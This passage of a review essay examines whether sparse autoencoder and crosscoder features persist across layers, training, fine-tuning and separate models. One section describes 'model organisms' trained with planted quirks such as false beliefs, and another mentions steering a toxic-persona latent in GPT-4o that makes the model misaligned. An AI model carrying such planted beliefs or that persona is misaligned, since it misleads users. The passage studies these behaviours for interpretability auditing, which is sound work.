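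Small effects can also count as "strong", because most latents are zero on nearly every token and so have small standard deviations. If t has a value of 5 on 0.2% of tokens and zero elsewhere, its standard deviation over all tokens is 0.22. A drop of 0.45, or 9% of its value when active, would count as a strong effect. The triples aren't independent either, since the same u and t can appear with many different s.

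The 88% supports cosine as a test of sameness less than it seems to, because one feature can cause another without being the same feature. Suppose s detects the word "evidence", u detects legal language and t detects evidence in court. Suppose also that s and u are at right angles, that each has a cosine of 0.6 with t, and that t fires above a score of 2. If s and u both have a value of 2, either one alone gives t a score of 1.2, while together they give 2.4. Removing u stops t from firing, so u is a cause of t, but legal language and evidence in court are different features.

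Droste and colleagues therefore show that cosine similarity misses most causes, a serious problem for flow graphs meant to explain where features come from, but they don't show that it misses most cases of the same feature persisting. Testing that would require looking for pairs of features with low cosine similarity that fire on the same texts and have the same effect on later layers.

### One dictionary for every layer

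Features don't need to be matched across layers if all layers share a dictionary. Lawson and colleagues trained one TopK autoencoder on the activations from every layer of a model, treating each layer's activation as a separate example. Each latent therefore has the same direction at every layer by construction, though its value can differ between layers.

Over 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers, but on a single token a latent was often active at only one. The researchers had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on in later layers.

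To measure this, the team treated the layers at which a latent fires as a distribution, weighted by the latent's activation at each layer. If a latent fires only at layer 3 on half of its tokens and only at layer 9 on the other half, the average layer is 6 and the total variance is 9, but the variance within any single token is zero. In the Pythia models, the variance within a single token was only about 1–10% of a latent's total variance.

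So even a latent that all the layers share by design doesn't usually stay active as a token moves through the model. One reason may be that features drift away from the latent's fixed direction. Another is that the autoencoder keeps only 32 latents per activation, so a feature can be dropped when later layers add others.

The team also used the tuned lens to convert each layer's activations into coordinates closer to those of the final layer. Latents then stayed active over somewhat more layers on each token, but the overall pattern was similar. This suggests that a simple change of axes isn't the whole explanation. It doesn't rule out drift, because the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output and may not align features that have little effect on that output.

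### Crosscoders

A crosscoder allows a feature's direction to change. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, defined it by the equations

z = ReLU(Σ_ℓ W_enc^ℓ h_ℓ + b_enc)

ĥ_ℓ = W_dec^ℓ z + b_dec^ℓ

The encoder adds up evidence from all the layers and gives each latent one value per token. The decoder then uses that value to rebuild every layer, with a separate vector for each. These vectors can have any length, and a latent that writes nothing at some layer has a vector of length zero there. The loss is

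L = Σ_ℓ ‖h_ℓ − ĥ_ℓ‖² + Σ_i z_i Σ_ℓ ‖d_i^ℓ‖

where d_i^ℓ is latent i's decoder vector at layer ℓ. The same equations work for two models in place of two layers.

On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder had a much lower loss than separate autoencoders with the same total number of latents, so the layers contain a lot of redundant structure. However, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computing power as the separate autoencoders to reach a given loss. For most of its latents, the decoder vector was longest at one layer and got shorter on either side, often over much of the model. The directions of these vectors were much more stable across layers than expected by chance, but they still drifted substantially, even where the vectors stayed long.

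Lindsey and colleagues used a smaller crosscoder, covering the residual stream before an MLP and that MLP's output, to find a likely source of the drift. Many latents wrote to both places, but their decoder directions in the two were only weakly related. The MLP seems to take in many features along one direction and output them along another. Matching features by a threshold on decoder cosine would then count a new feature at every such step.

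Lindsey and colleagues note that features at different layers count as the same in a crosscoder if they are active on the same inputs, and in a single dictionary for all layers if they have the same direction. Each crosscoder latent has only one value per token, shared by all layers, so it can't be active at layer 3 and inactive at layer 9. Its consistency across layers is therefore true by definition and isn't an empirical result.

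### Is a shared latent a finding?

Whether a crosscoder merges two features depends partly on how its designers measure sparsity. Suppose one feature exists only at layer 3 and another only at layer 9, and they always occur together. The penalty above is 1 + 1 = 2 for two separate latents, each with a value of 1 and a decoder vector of length 1. It is also 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 for one shared latent that writes to both layers. If the penalty instead used the length of the two decoder vectors joined into one, it would be only √2 ≈ 1.41 for the shared latent. Under TopK, the shared latent would take up one active place instead of two. Even when the penalties are equal, merging the features frees a latent to represent another feature.

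A shared latent can therefore describe two features that merely occur together. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tested whether crosscoder latents really draw on several layers. For each latent, they computed

c = Σ_ℓ S_ℓ / max_ℓ S_ℓ

in two ways. In norm coherence, S_ℓ is the length of the latent's decoder vector at layer ℓ. In functional coherence, it is the average relative change in the latent's value when the crosscoder's input from layer ℓ is set to zero. With eight layers, c can range from 1 to 8. If removing one layer changes the value by 80% and removing any of the other seven changes it by 10%, then c = 1.5 / 0.8 ≈ 1.9.

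On Pythia 410M, standard crosscoders had an average norm coherence above 7 but a functional coherence of about 2. Most latents wrote to all eight layers but took their values from one or two. A value computed from one layer can help reconstruct the others because activations at neighbouring layers are similar.

The team proposed two changes, factorisation and masking. Factorisation builds each latent's weights at all layers from shared components, so the layers no longer have independent weights. Masking hides each layer's input with a probability of 5% during training, while the autoencoder still has to rebuild every layer. This penalises latents that rely on a single layer. Together, the two changes roughly doubled functional coherence, but factorisation alone did not raise it.

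The average scores for classifying texts, out of 100, were:

| Model | Separate autoencoders | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia 410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The version without masking did best on every model, so the better classification didn't come from making latents depend on more layers. Each result also comes from one training run.

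Functional coherence was a fair test of the standard crosscoder, because nothing in its training rewarded a high score. It is a much weaker test of the masked version, whose training hid some layers and penalized reliance on any single one. A high score also doesn't show that a latent detects the same thing at each layer. The latent could respond to legal words at layer 3 and to an argumentative tone at layer 9.

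A better control would encode each layer separately. Researchers could hide every layer except layer 3, record the latent's values on new texts, and then repeat this for layer 9. If the latent is invariant, the two sets of values should agree, including on texts chosen to separate legal words from an argumentative tone. Dictionaries trained separately on each layer should also contain latents that match its direction at that layer and its firing pattern. Such a match would be evidence of invariance because separate training does not enforce it.

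Two null baselines would help. Training a crosscoder on layer 3 activations from one text and layer 9 activations from an unrelated text would show how much sharing the crosscoder's design produces when the layers have nothing in common. Training it on an untrained language model would show how much sharing comes from the residual stream, which carries information about the input token forward even without training.

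### The same direction, but fewer texts

Balcells and colleagues found a latent at layer 2 of GPT-2 that fires on "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a related latent at layer 4 that specialises in court evidence. Suppose the two have a decoder cosine of 0.9. In a million tokens, suppose the first fires on 1,000, of which 400 are about courts, and the second fires on exactly those 400. For simplicity, assume each latent has a constant value whenever it fires.

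| Criterion | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Cosine of 0.9 | The same feature |
| Firing overlap | Jaccard index of 0.4 | Different features |
| Correlation | 0.63, below the 0.95 threshold | One feature disappeared and another appeared |
| Necessity | 1.0 | The later feature is a special case of the earlier one |
| Effect of the earlier latent on the later one | Removing the first silences the second | The later feature depends on the earlier one |
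| Effect on the model's output | The first affects all 1,000 tokens, the second only 400 | Different features |

The last two rows are assumptions about what the interventions would find, and they concern different questions, because one latent can cause another without having the same function. Steering might not show whether two latents are the same feature even if their directions were identical, because a vector added at layer 2 passes through two more layers than one added at layer 4.

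None of these criteria shows whether the model or the sparse autoencoder narrowed the feature. As with the sarcasm latent, the later latent's scores before the threshold is applied could help distinguish the two. If scientific texts score just below the threshold, the model still represents scientific evidence along the latent's direction. If they score near zero, a linear probe could show whether the model now represents that information elsewhere.

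The layer-4 dictionary may also contain a second latent for scientific evidence. If so, it has split the concept, which a larger dictionary might have done at layer 2 as well. Training several dictionaries of the same size and sparsity at each layer would settle this. If nearly all the layer-2 dictionaries contain the general latent and nearly all the layer-4 dictionaries contain the specialised ones, the model has probably changed how it represents evidence. If both kinds of latent appear at both layers, the difference was due to chance in dictionary training.

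### From one layer to the model

Wang and colleagues found their toxic persona latent at the middle layer of GPT-4o. If the evidence at that layer is good, it supports the claim that GPT-4o has such a feature, even if nobody finds the feature at every layer, because the model represents whatever its middle layer represents.

The claim that a model has no such feature requires much more evidence, because the feature might form at a later layer, or an earlier layer might have used it and removed it. A researcher would have to search all the layers, with linear probes as well as dictionaries.

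To claim that the same feature persists through the model, researchers would need to find it in separately trained dictionaries at several layers and compare the agreement between layers with the agreement between seeds at each layer. The feature's values should also agree across layers on new texts. Wherever its direction changes, an intervention should show that the earlier version produces the later one.

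A claim about what a feature does needs to specify the layer. Cho, Wu and colleagues studied latents that detect a single word and found that deleting those in early layers disrupts the layers that follow, while deleting those in late layers changes the output directly. The effects also differed between types of autoencoder trained on the same model, so a comparison across layers has to use a single type. A team that steered only the middle layer of GPT-4o can report that adding a direction there makes the model misaligned, but it would need another experiment to find out whether adding it ten layers earlier does the same.

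## Do features survive changes in how the language model was trained?

Comparisons across seeds, texts or neighbouring layers use a single language model. Further training changes that model, so a feature with no counterpart afterwards may have disappeared from the model. The change can be small, as between two checkpoints of one training run, or larger, as when fine-tuning turns a base model into a chatbot. Models trained separately from scratch may not share the same internal axes.

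### Why an old dictionary can miss a feature that is still there

The cheapest test is to run the old model's autoencoder on the new model. Suppose a latent reads the direction (1, 0) and fires when its score exceeds 1. In the old model, a concept adds (2, 0) to the activation, so the latent fires with a score of 2. Further training could have any of these effects:

| Effect of training | What the activation contains when the concept is present | Latent's score |
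|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | 2 |
| The direction rotates by 70° | (0.68, 1.88) | 0.68 |
| Everything else now adds −1.5 along the old direction | (2, 0) + (−1.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| The feature splits into two narrower ones, each 65° from the old direction | (0.85, 1.81) or (0.85, −1.81) | 0.85 |
| The feature disappears | (0, 0) | 0 |

The latent does not activate in any of the last four cases, but the model has lost the concept in only one of them. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that a low score from a fixed autoencoder may not mean the model has lost the concept. A newly trained autoencoder could find the rotated or split feature, but it might also miss a feature that an autoencoder trained from another seed would have found.

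### Seven checkpoints of one training run

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, followed latents through the training of Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M. They trained new TopK autoencoders on four layers at each of seven checkpoints, from step 0, when the weights are still random, to the final step, 143,000. They paired latents from successive checkpoints by how well their values correlated over 20,000 tokens, and accepted pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. They called a latent persistent if it was stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0.

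At the end of training, the smaller model had 2,408 active latents, of which 51 were persistent, and the larger model had 4,114, of which 49 were. In the smaller model, 37 of the persistent latents were already present at step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, when the model still predicted text badly.

Latents that fired broadly lasted much longer than narrow ones. In the smaller model, 43% of the broadest quarter of latents at step 1,000 survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. In the larger model, the figures were 38% and 0.4%.

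It isn't clear how much of this difference comes from changes in the language model. To survive from step 1,000 to the end, a latent must be matched five times in a row. If each new dictionary contained a match for 84% of broad latents and 36% of narrow ones, independently each time, about 0.84⁵ = 42% and 0.36⁵ = 0.6% would survive, even if the model had stopped changing at step 1,000. Different seeds alone could plausibly produce match rates like these, since frequent latents also match better between dictionaries trained on an unchanged model.

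Training several dictionaries at one checkpoint and matching them to one another would settle the question. Stecher and colleagues did repeat their analysis with other seeds and found about 50 persistent latents each time, with the number varying by at most 12%, but similar counts don't show that the same latents persisted. The main dictionaries were also trained on only about 256,000 activations each, a twentieth of the smallest number that Ghosh and colleagues tested.

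The survival rates are also hard to reconcile with the number of persistent latents. The smaller model had 3,198 active latents at step 1,000, so 43% of the broadest quarter would be about 340, but the team counts only 37 latents present at all six later checkpoints. The paper's appendix mentions further criteria for the persistent group, which may explain the gap. Until someone explains the gap, the 43% is better evidence that broad latents outlast narrow ones than of how many survive.

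None of these results cover rare features. Stecher and colleagues ignored latents that fired on fewer than 0.5% of tokens. The average stable latent in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries fired on 0.44% of tokens, so this cutoff would have excluded it.

### Are the persistent latents important?

The team removed all the persistent latents from all four layers at once and measured how much worse the model predicted text. For comparison, they removed similar numbers of two other kinds of latent. Latents of the first kind were less persistent but also "covered" many others, meaning they fired on most of the tokens where those others fired. Latents of the second kind fired about as often but covered no others. The table gives the rise in loss, in nats, with 95% intervals. The smaller model's normal loss is about 2.9 nats.

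| Latents removed | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Less persistent, covering many others | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Covering no others | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the larger model, the persistent latents clearly matter most. In the smaller one, the intervals for the first two groups overlap a lot, so persistence may not have made much difference. The paper reports that the smaller model's persistent latents have about 91 times the effect of the last group, but this ratio means little because the last group's effect is practically zero.

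In the smaller model, the 32 persistent latents with reasonably confident labels had no measurable effect on the loss as a group. Removing them raised it by 0.001 nats (−0.31 to 0.17), while removing the other 19, which lacked such labels, raised it by 0.91 (0.06 to 2.55). Many of those 19 fired on fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, or on the symbol that replaces text a computer can't decode.

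### Firing settled before direction

At step 1,000, the persistent latents already fired on much the same tokens as they did at the end of training, but their decoder directions were still close to random relative to their final ones and approached them only over the rest of the run. Replacing the final directions in the dictionaries with those from step 1,000 raised the loss by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger one, about as much as removing the latents.

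Whether these features survived training therefore depends on the matching criterion. Matching latents by when they fire suggests that most of them formed in the first 1% of training, while matching by direction suggests that they were still forming long afterwards.

The comparison favours firing, though, because the team selected these latents for how well their firing correlated from one checkpoint to the next, not for their direction. Selecting latents by direction might have produced a group whose directions settled early. The model's axes may also have rotated as a whole during training, which would lower the cosine for every feature. Estimating and undoing that shared rotation would show how far individual features had moved relative to the rest.

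Some of the early agreement in firing may come from the text. About a third of the persistent latents were already weakly active at step 0, before the model had learned anything. Heap and colleagues found that latents that detect particular words appear even in models with random weights. Such latents could keep the same firing pattern throughout training.

A dictionary can fail without the model getting worse. At layer 11 of Pythia 160M, the number of active latents fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, and no persistent latents remained, yet the model's loss kept improving. The activations at that layer had collapsed into far fewer dimensions, and by the end of training, replacing them with the autoencoder's reconstruction harmed the model more than replacing them with their average. Training the autoencoder on ten times as much data raised the number of active latents only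 from 37 to 38. The drop in active latents doesn't show that the model lost hundreds of features, because the autoencoder had stopped working at that layer.

### Features that move between layers

Järve and colleagues studied a small image-classifying vision transformer over 300 passes through its training data. They looked for each latent in every layer at many checkpoints, both by applying the latent's own autoencoder to the activations there and by finding the best match in an autoencoder trained on those activations. They kept the higher of the two correlations so that a failure of one method alone would not make a feature seem to disappear.

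Most of the change came early in training, as in the Pythia models. As training continued, the layer where a feature was most detectable tended to shift earlier, by about 2.5 layers on average where the effect was strongest. At most 4% of the features from any starting point moved more than one layer deeper. Features in the deeper layers stabilized sooner and more firmly than those in the shallow ones. Comparing each layer only with itself would have counted a feature that moved from layer 5 to layer 3 as one feature disappearing and another appearing.

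"Stable" means something weaker here than in the seed studies. A feature is stable if it stays near one layer, and it counts as present wherever its similarity exceeds half its highest similarity anywhere else. If a latent's best match has a correlation of only 0.2, any match above 0.1 counts as the same feature. Keeping the higher of two scores also raises the score expected by chance. Järve and colleagues did not repeat the study with other seeds, so movement between layers is a good hypothesis about this model and perhaps about others.

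### Reusing a dictionary after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually changes a model less than the early stages of its original training do. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues reported that autoencoders usually transfer between base and chat models. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, take this to mean that fine-tuning preserves most features. But transfer is measured as an average over all activations, so a dictionary can reconstruct them quite well and still lack the latent a researcher wants, as happened with the refusal latent.

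Naghashyar and colleagues studied a larger change, in which a version of Llama 3.1 8B had learned to answer questions about images. They took public autoencoders trained on the original model and trained them further on the new model's activations. When they used only text tokens, the decoder directions stayed close to the originals at every layer. With image tokens, the directions rotated a lot in the early layers and matched the originals only in later ones. One dictionary can therefore fit a changed model well on one kind of input and badly on another.

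Part of the difference may come from the amount of training. The text version was trained on 3.2 million tokens and the image version on 28.4 million, so the image version's directions had more time to move. A null step, which retrains the autoencoder on the unchanged model, would show how much the directions move without fine-tuning. It would also help with the team's definition of an adapted feature, which requires a latent to be among the quarter whose directions rotated most, because some latents will fall in that quarter even if fine-tuning has changed nothing.

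A graded series of models gives better evidence than a single comparison before and after fine-tuning. *MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026) fine-tuned three models on seven mixtures of questions, with the share of answers that were new to the model ranging from 0% to 100%. The more new facts a mixture contained, the more wrong answers the model gave afterwards. The study then applied autoencoders trained on the original models to all the fine-tuned versions and looked for latents whose values rose or fell steadily as the share of new facts grew.

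A dictionary could also fit steadily worse as that share grew, so the trend alone doesn't show that a feature changed. But steering with some of these latents, one at a time, restored part of the lost accuracy in models trained only on unknown facts. A copy trained only on known facts could also answer 72–87% of the recovered facts. So the old directions still affected the fine-tuned models, whether or not the latents' values were still accurate.

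### When a crosscoder wrongly reports a new feature

Researchers can also train a crosscoder on a base model and its chat version together. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that when the crosscoder uses an L1 penalty, a latent whose decoder vector for the base model has a length of zero often does not represent a feature created by chat training. They identified two reasons for this.

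They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length a to a model's activation, the latent's value is 1, and the crosscoder gives it a decoder vector of length d in the right direction. The loss is then

(a − d)² + λd

which is lowest at d = a − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 2, a contribution of 3 in the chat model gets a vector of length 2, and a contribution of 1 in the base model gets a vector of length 0. The feature was present in the base model at a third of its later strength, but the crosscoder reports it as completely new.

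The other error, latent decoupling, occurs when the base model has the feature but the crosscoder uses other latents to reconstruct it there. In the simplest case, the dictionary contains two copies of one latent, one writing only to the base model and the other only to the chat model. The L1 penalty doesn't discourage this, because it is the same for two such latents as for one that writes to both models. The team found pairs like this with a cosine similarity of 1.

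To detect both errors, the team asks how much of the supposedly new latent the base model's activations already contain. For a latent with values f and chat decoder vector d, they find the number β that minimises

Σ ‖β f d − h‖²

over many tokens, first with h as the base model's activation and then as the chat model's. The ratio of the first β to the second is near 0 for a feature found only in the chat model and near 1 for one that is equally strong in both. In the shrinkage example, it would be 1/3. Running the same test separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error shows which problem occurred. Decoupled features appear in the reconstruction, and shrunken ones in the error.

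Minder and colleagues applied the test to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. With an L1 crosscoder, 3,176 latents appeared to belong only to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. With a BatchTopK crosscoder, fewer latents appeared to be chat-only, and most of those passed. BatchTopK has no penalty that shrinks the vectors, and it discourages duplicate latents because two copies take up two active places instead of one. The choice of sparsity rule therefore greatly changed how many features appeared to differ between the same two models.

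The team also checked whether the new latents explain the chat model's behaviour. They added groups of latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far its predictions were from normal. With BatchTopK, they ranked the 3,176 latents that looked most specific to the chat model. Adding the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first few words of a response, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. With L1, the same ranking was not useful, but ranking the latents by the new test worked nearly as well as BatchTopK.

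A latent that passes the test can still represent an old feature that now fires on different texts. For example, the base model might have a feature for fear in stories, and chat training might make it fire when a user asks the model whether it gets scared. On those questions, only the chat model's activations contain the feature, so the latent looks new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish an old feature used in new contexts from a new feature. Searching for the latent's direction in several dictionaries trained on the base model with varied text would help.

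### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

Researchers often test interpretability methods on "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a known quirk. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether the results of these tests depend on how the quirk was trained in. They trained 61 small models, each with one of three quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines when discussing the military. Some models learned from example conversations, some from documents that mentioned the quirk indirectly, and some from pairs of better and worse answers. In one version, the team changed or added a small portion of the data used in the model's original preference training, which is closer to how a real quirk might arise.

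Within each group, the team adjusted the training so that the models showed the quirk about equally often, but the methods' success still varied widely. For example, activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations, identified the quirk in 41.1% of attempts on the directly trained models but in 16.3% on models that had learned the same quirks by imitating another model's answers. Shuffling the training data made little difference for the cake quirk, the only one the team tested this way, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the variation.

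The team left autoencoders out of the main results because the method found so little signal. In an appendix, they report applying a public dictionary of 16,384 latents, trained on the original Gemma 3 1B, to 12 of the altered models. They took the latents whose values had risen most, up to 150, and counted how many had labels related to the quirk. On prompts unrelated to the quirk, one of the 12 models exceeded the null baseline, scoring 0.062 against 0.057. The team set that baseline at the 95th percentile of control scores, so there would be about a 46% chance of at least one model exceeding it even if none had real signal.

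The autoencoder did better on prompts about the right topic. All five submarine models exceeded the baseline on military prompts, but only one of the seven Italian-food models exceeded it on food prompts, and only on one of the two measures. A researcher would already need to know roughly what to look for to choose such prompts.

There was too little signal to rank the models, so these results don't show which kind of training leaves clearer latents. The quirks may still have left features that went undetected because the dictionary had no suitable latent, the latent's label was poor, or the layer was wrong.

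The results from the other methods still matter for research on features, because they show that two models can behave the same way but differ in what researchers can find inside them. Before claiming that a latent indicates a behaviour in general, researchers should test it in models that acquired the behaviour in different ways.

### Separately trained models

Researchers can't directly compare decoder directions from separately trained models, because the models' internal axes can be unrelated. If the models have different numbers of dimensions, the cosine between their decoder directions is undefined.

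Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared how latents are arranged relative to one another. They ran both models on the same text and paired each latent with the latent in the other dictionary whose values correlated best with its own. They then applied SVCCA, which reduces each set of decoder directions to its main dimensions and measures how well a linear transformation of one set can reproduce the other.

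For the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired latents. It was 0.84 for the base and instruction-tuned versions of the first Gemma 2B model. The pairing mattered even within a single topic. Between two Pythia models, latents about time scored 0.59 with the best pairing and 0.05 with the pairs shuffled within that topic.

These scores cover only a minority of the latents. The team removed pairs that fired mainly on punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top word in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. That typically left about 20% of the pairs, but only 2–4% for some less thoroughly trained dictionaries, so the share depends on the dictionaries as well as the language models. The correlations for the Gemma models came from only 22,500 tokens, in which a latent that fires on one token in a thousand would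 fire about 22 times.

A perfect SVCCA score wouldn't show that the individual features match. Suppose both models arrange the months in a circle, as researchers have found in several language models, and each month in one model is paired with the following month in the other, so that January is paired with February and December with January. Every pair is wrong, but rotating one circle by a twelfth of a turn lines them up exactly, so SVCCA would give a score of 1. Evidence that two latents detect the same thing has to come from when they fire. Lan and colleagues found that the two kinds of similarity can diverge, since some sets of pairs had an average correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score of about 0.03.

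Lan and colleagues have good evidence that different models arrange some related concepts in similar ways, but much less evidence that they share individual features. A stricter test would use half of the matched pairs to learn a transformation from one model's axes to the other's, then apply it to the other half. If the held-out latents then pointed in nearly the same direction as their partners, fired on the same new texts and had the same effect when used for steering, it would be reasonable to call them the same features.

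## Is there a single set of features to be found?

Invariance tests check what stays the same when the instrument changes, so they assume there is something definite to find. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. If a model's features aren't identifiable, two dictionaries can differ without either being wrong, and better training won't make them match.

Researchers disagree about whether features are identifiable. Some think no dictionary is privileged, and each size divides up the activations in another valid way. Others think many concepts are curved shapes, which different sets of latents can cover equally well. A third group thinks a model has definite, atomic features, and autoencoders find the most common ones first. These views predict different things about what a larger or less sparse dictionary will contain, so changing a dictionary's size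 and sparsity is a good way to test them.

### Larger dictionaries add latents and combine old ones

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature breaks down into others. They tested completeness by adding a latent from a large dictionary to a smaller one, a method they call "stitching". If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the stitched dictionary probably contains the same information twice.

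On GPT-2 small, latents in a larger dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction if their cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. A dictionary of 1,536 latents had 657 of these when compared with one of 768. One of them fired on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it.

This shows that small dictionaries are incomplete. People who believe in definite features can accept that, since a dictionary with 768 latents has to leave something out. Evidence that latents aren't atomic is a greater challenge to their view. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a 49,152-latent dictionary, treating each direction as an activation. The second autoencoder rebuilt each direction from about four of its 2,304 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein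 into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. These parts resembled latents in ordinary dictionaries with about 2,304 latents.

The parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. A language model that saw only the parts' labels picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, but the team had written those labels partly from the latent being tested, which made the task easier. A good decomposition also doesn't rule out a separate Einstein feature, which a model might place near its science and Germany features because the concepts are related.

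### Splitting and absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied the first letter of a word, a property with a known right answer. They trained linear probes to detect each letter in Gemma 2 2B's activations and looked for matching latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries.

One dictionary had one latent for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". This is feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a general one. Splitting does little harm if a researcher finds all the narrow latents.

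Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another dictionary, a latent fired on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating it damaged the model's ability to name the first letter, but the effect was no longer significant once the S component was removed from the latent's direction.

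The sparsity penalty favors absorption. Let s and t be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short", and suppose the activation for "short" contains s + t. Two latents along s and t reconstruct this sum with a value of 1 each, for an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent with direction (s + t)/√2 and value √2 reconstructs it equally well, for a penalty of 1.41. One latent can represent both features here because "short" always starts with S.

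Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause of absorption in a simulation with four features. When the features fired independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature fired only when another did, its latent absorbed the other's direction. In language models, they found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

Comparing directions can't detect this problem, so an invariance test would have to compare when latents fire. In the simulation, the general latent kept the correct decoder direction but stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present. Two dictionaries could therefore have S latents with identical directions, even though one latent fails to fire on "short" and the other on "seven".

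### One ring, many dictionaries

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) questions the assumption that a concept corresponds to a single direction. It studies manifolds, which are curved shapes with few dimensions. At layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, activations for the days of the week formed a ring, and those for years formed a helix. Moving an activation from Wednesday's position towards Thursday's changed the model's answer smoothly, which is evidence that the model uses the ring.

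Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a ring of radius 1, with Monday at 0° and Tuesday at 51°. Dictionary A has four latents, pointing at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Dictionary B has the same four turned by 45°. Each encoder uses its decoder's directions and sets negative scores to zero. On Tuesday, they give:

| Dictionary | Active latents | Values | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° and 90° | 0.62 and 0.78 | (0.62, 0.78) |
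| B | 45° and 135° | 0.99 and 0.11 | (0.62, 0.78) |

Both dictionaries rebuild every point on the ring exactly, with at most two active latents. Averaged over the whole ring, both have an L1 penalty of 4/π, or about 1.27, so the training loss doesn't favor either one. But A's latent at 0° fires on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday, while B's latent at 45° fires on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, so they would get different labels. Their cosine similarity is 0.707, which counts as a match at the usual threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.75.

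A larger dictionary can cut the ring into shorter arcs. If n evenly spaced latents always take the best possible values, the average penalty is (n/π) tan(π/n), which is 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for 24. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained autoencoders of these sizes on a ring in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), and found that the loss fell gradually as the latents divided the ring more finely. Both the eight latents and the 24 cover the whole ring, so the smaller set isn't an incomplete version of the larger one.

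Dividing a common shape more finely can also use up latents that would otherwise detect rare features. Suppose the ring is present on 1% of tokens and the penalty weight λ is 0.1. A ninth latent lowers the average penalty on the ring by 0.012, which lowers the overall loss by 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.012 = 0.000012. A latent for a separate feature of strength 1, present on one token in 100,000, would lower the loss by less, 0.00001 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.000009. But a 25th latent on the ring would lower the loss by only about 0.0000005, so by then a latent for the rare feature is the better choice.

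Michaud and colleagues analysed the general case by assuming that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature covered by n latents is proportional to n^−β. When β is larger than α, the number of features covered grows in proportion to the number of latents, N. When β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), because a growing share of latents goes to features that already have some. In one simulation with a single curved feature, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features.

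The team doesn't know whether real autoencoders behave like this. Extra latents soon stopped helping when the points in the team's artificial shapes also varied in distance from the centre, and real features may well vary in strength in the same way.

Real dictionaries seem to spread curved concepts over many latents. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on Llama and found that reconstructing a shape took many more latents than it had dimensions. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, firing on every tenth year, and others responded to the decade. In synthetic data, small groups of latents covered whole shapes best when k was about 4. With a lower k, the shapes broke into pieces represented by unrelated latents, and with a higher k, many redundant latents fired at each point.

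### The case for atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* starts from the postulate that every activation has the form

f(x) = A z(x)

Here f(x) is the activation for input x. Each of the M columns of the matrix A is the direction of one atomic feature. The vector z(x) holds the features' strengths, which are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero. The directions must also be distinct enough that two different sets of strengths, each with at most K active features, can't produce the same activation.

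The team used this to prove a uniqueness theorem. No other dictionary can represent every activation exactly with fewer than K active features. A dictionary with fewer directions must use at least 2K active features on some input, and one with the same size and K must contain the same features in a different order.

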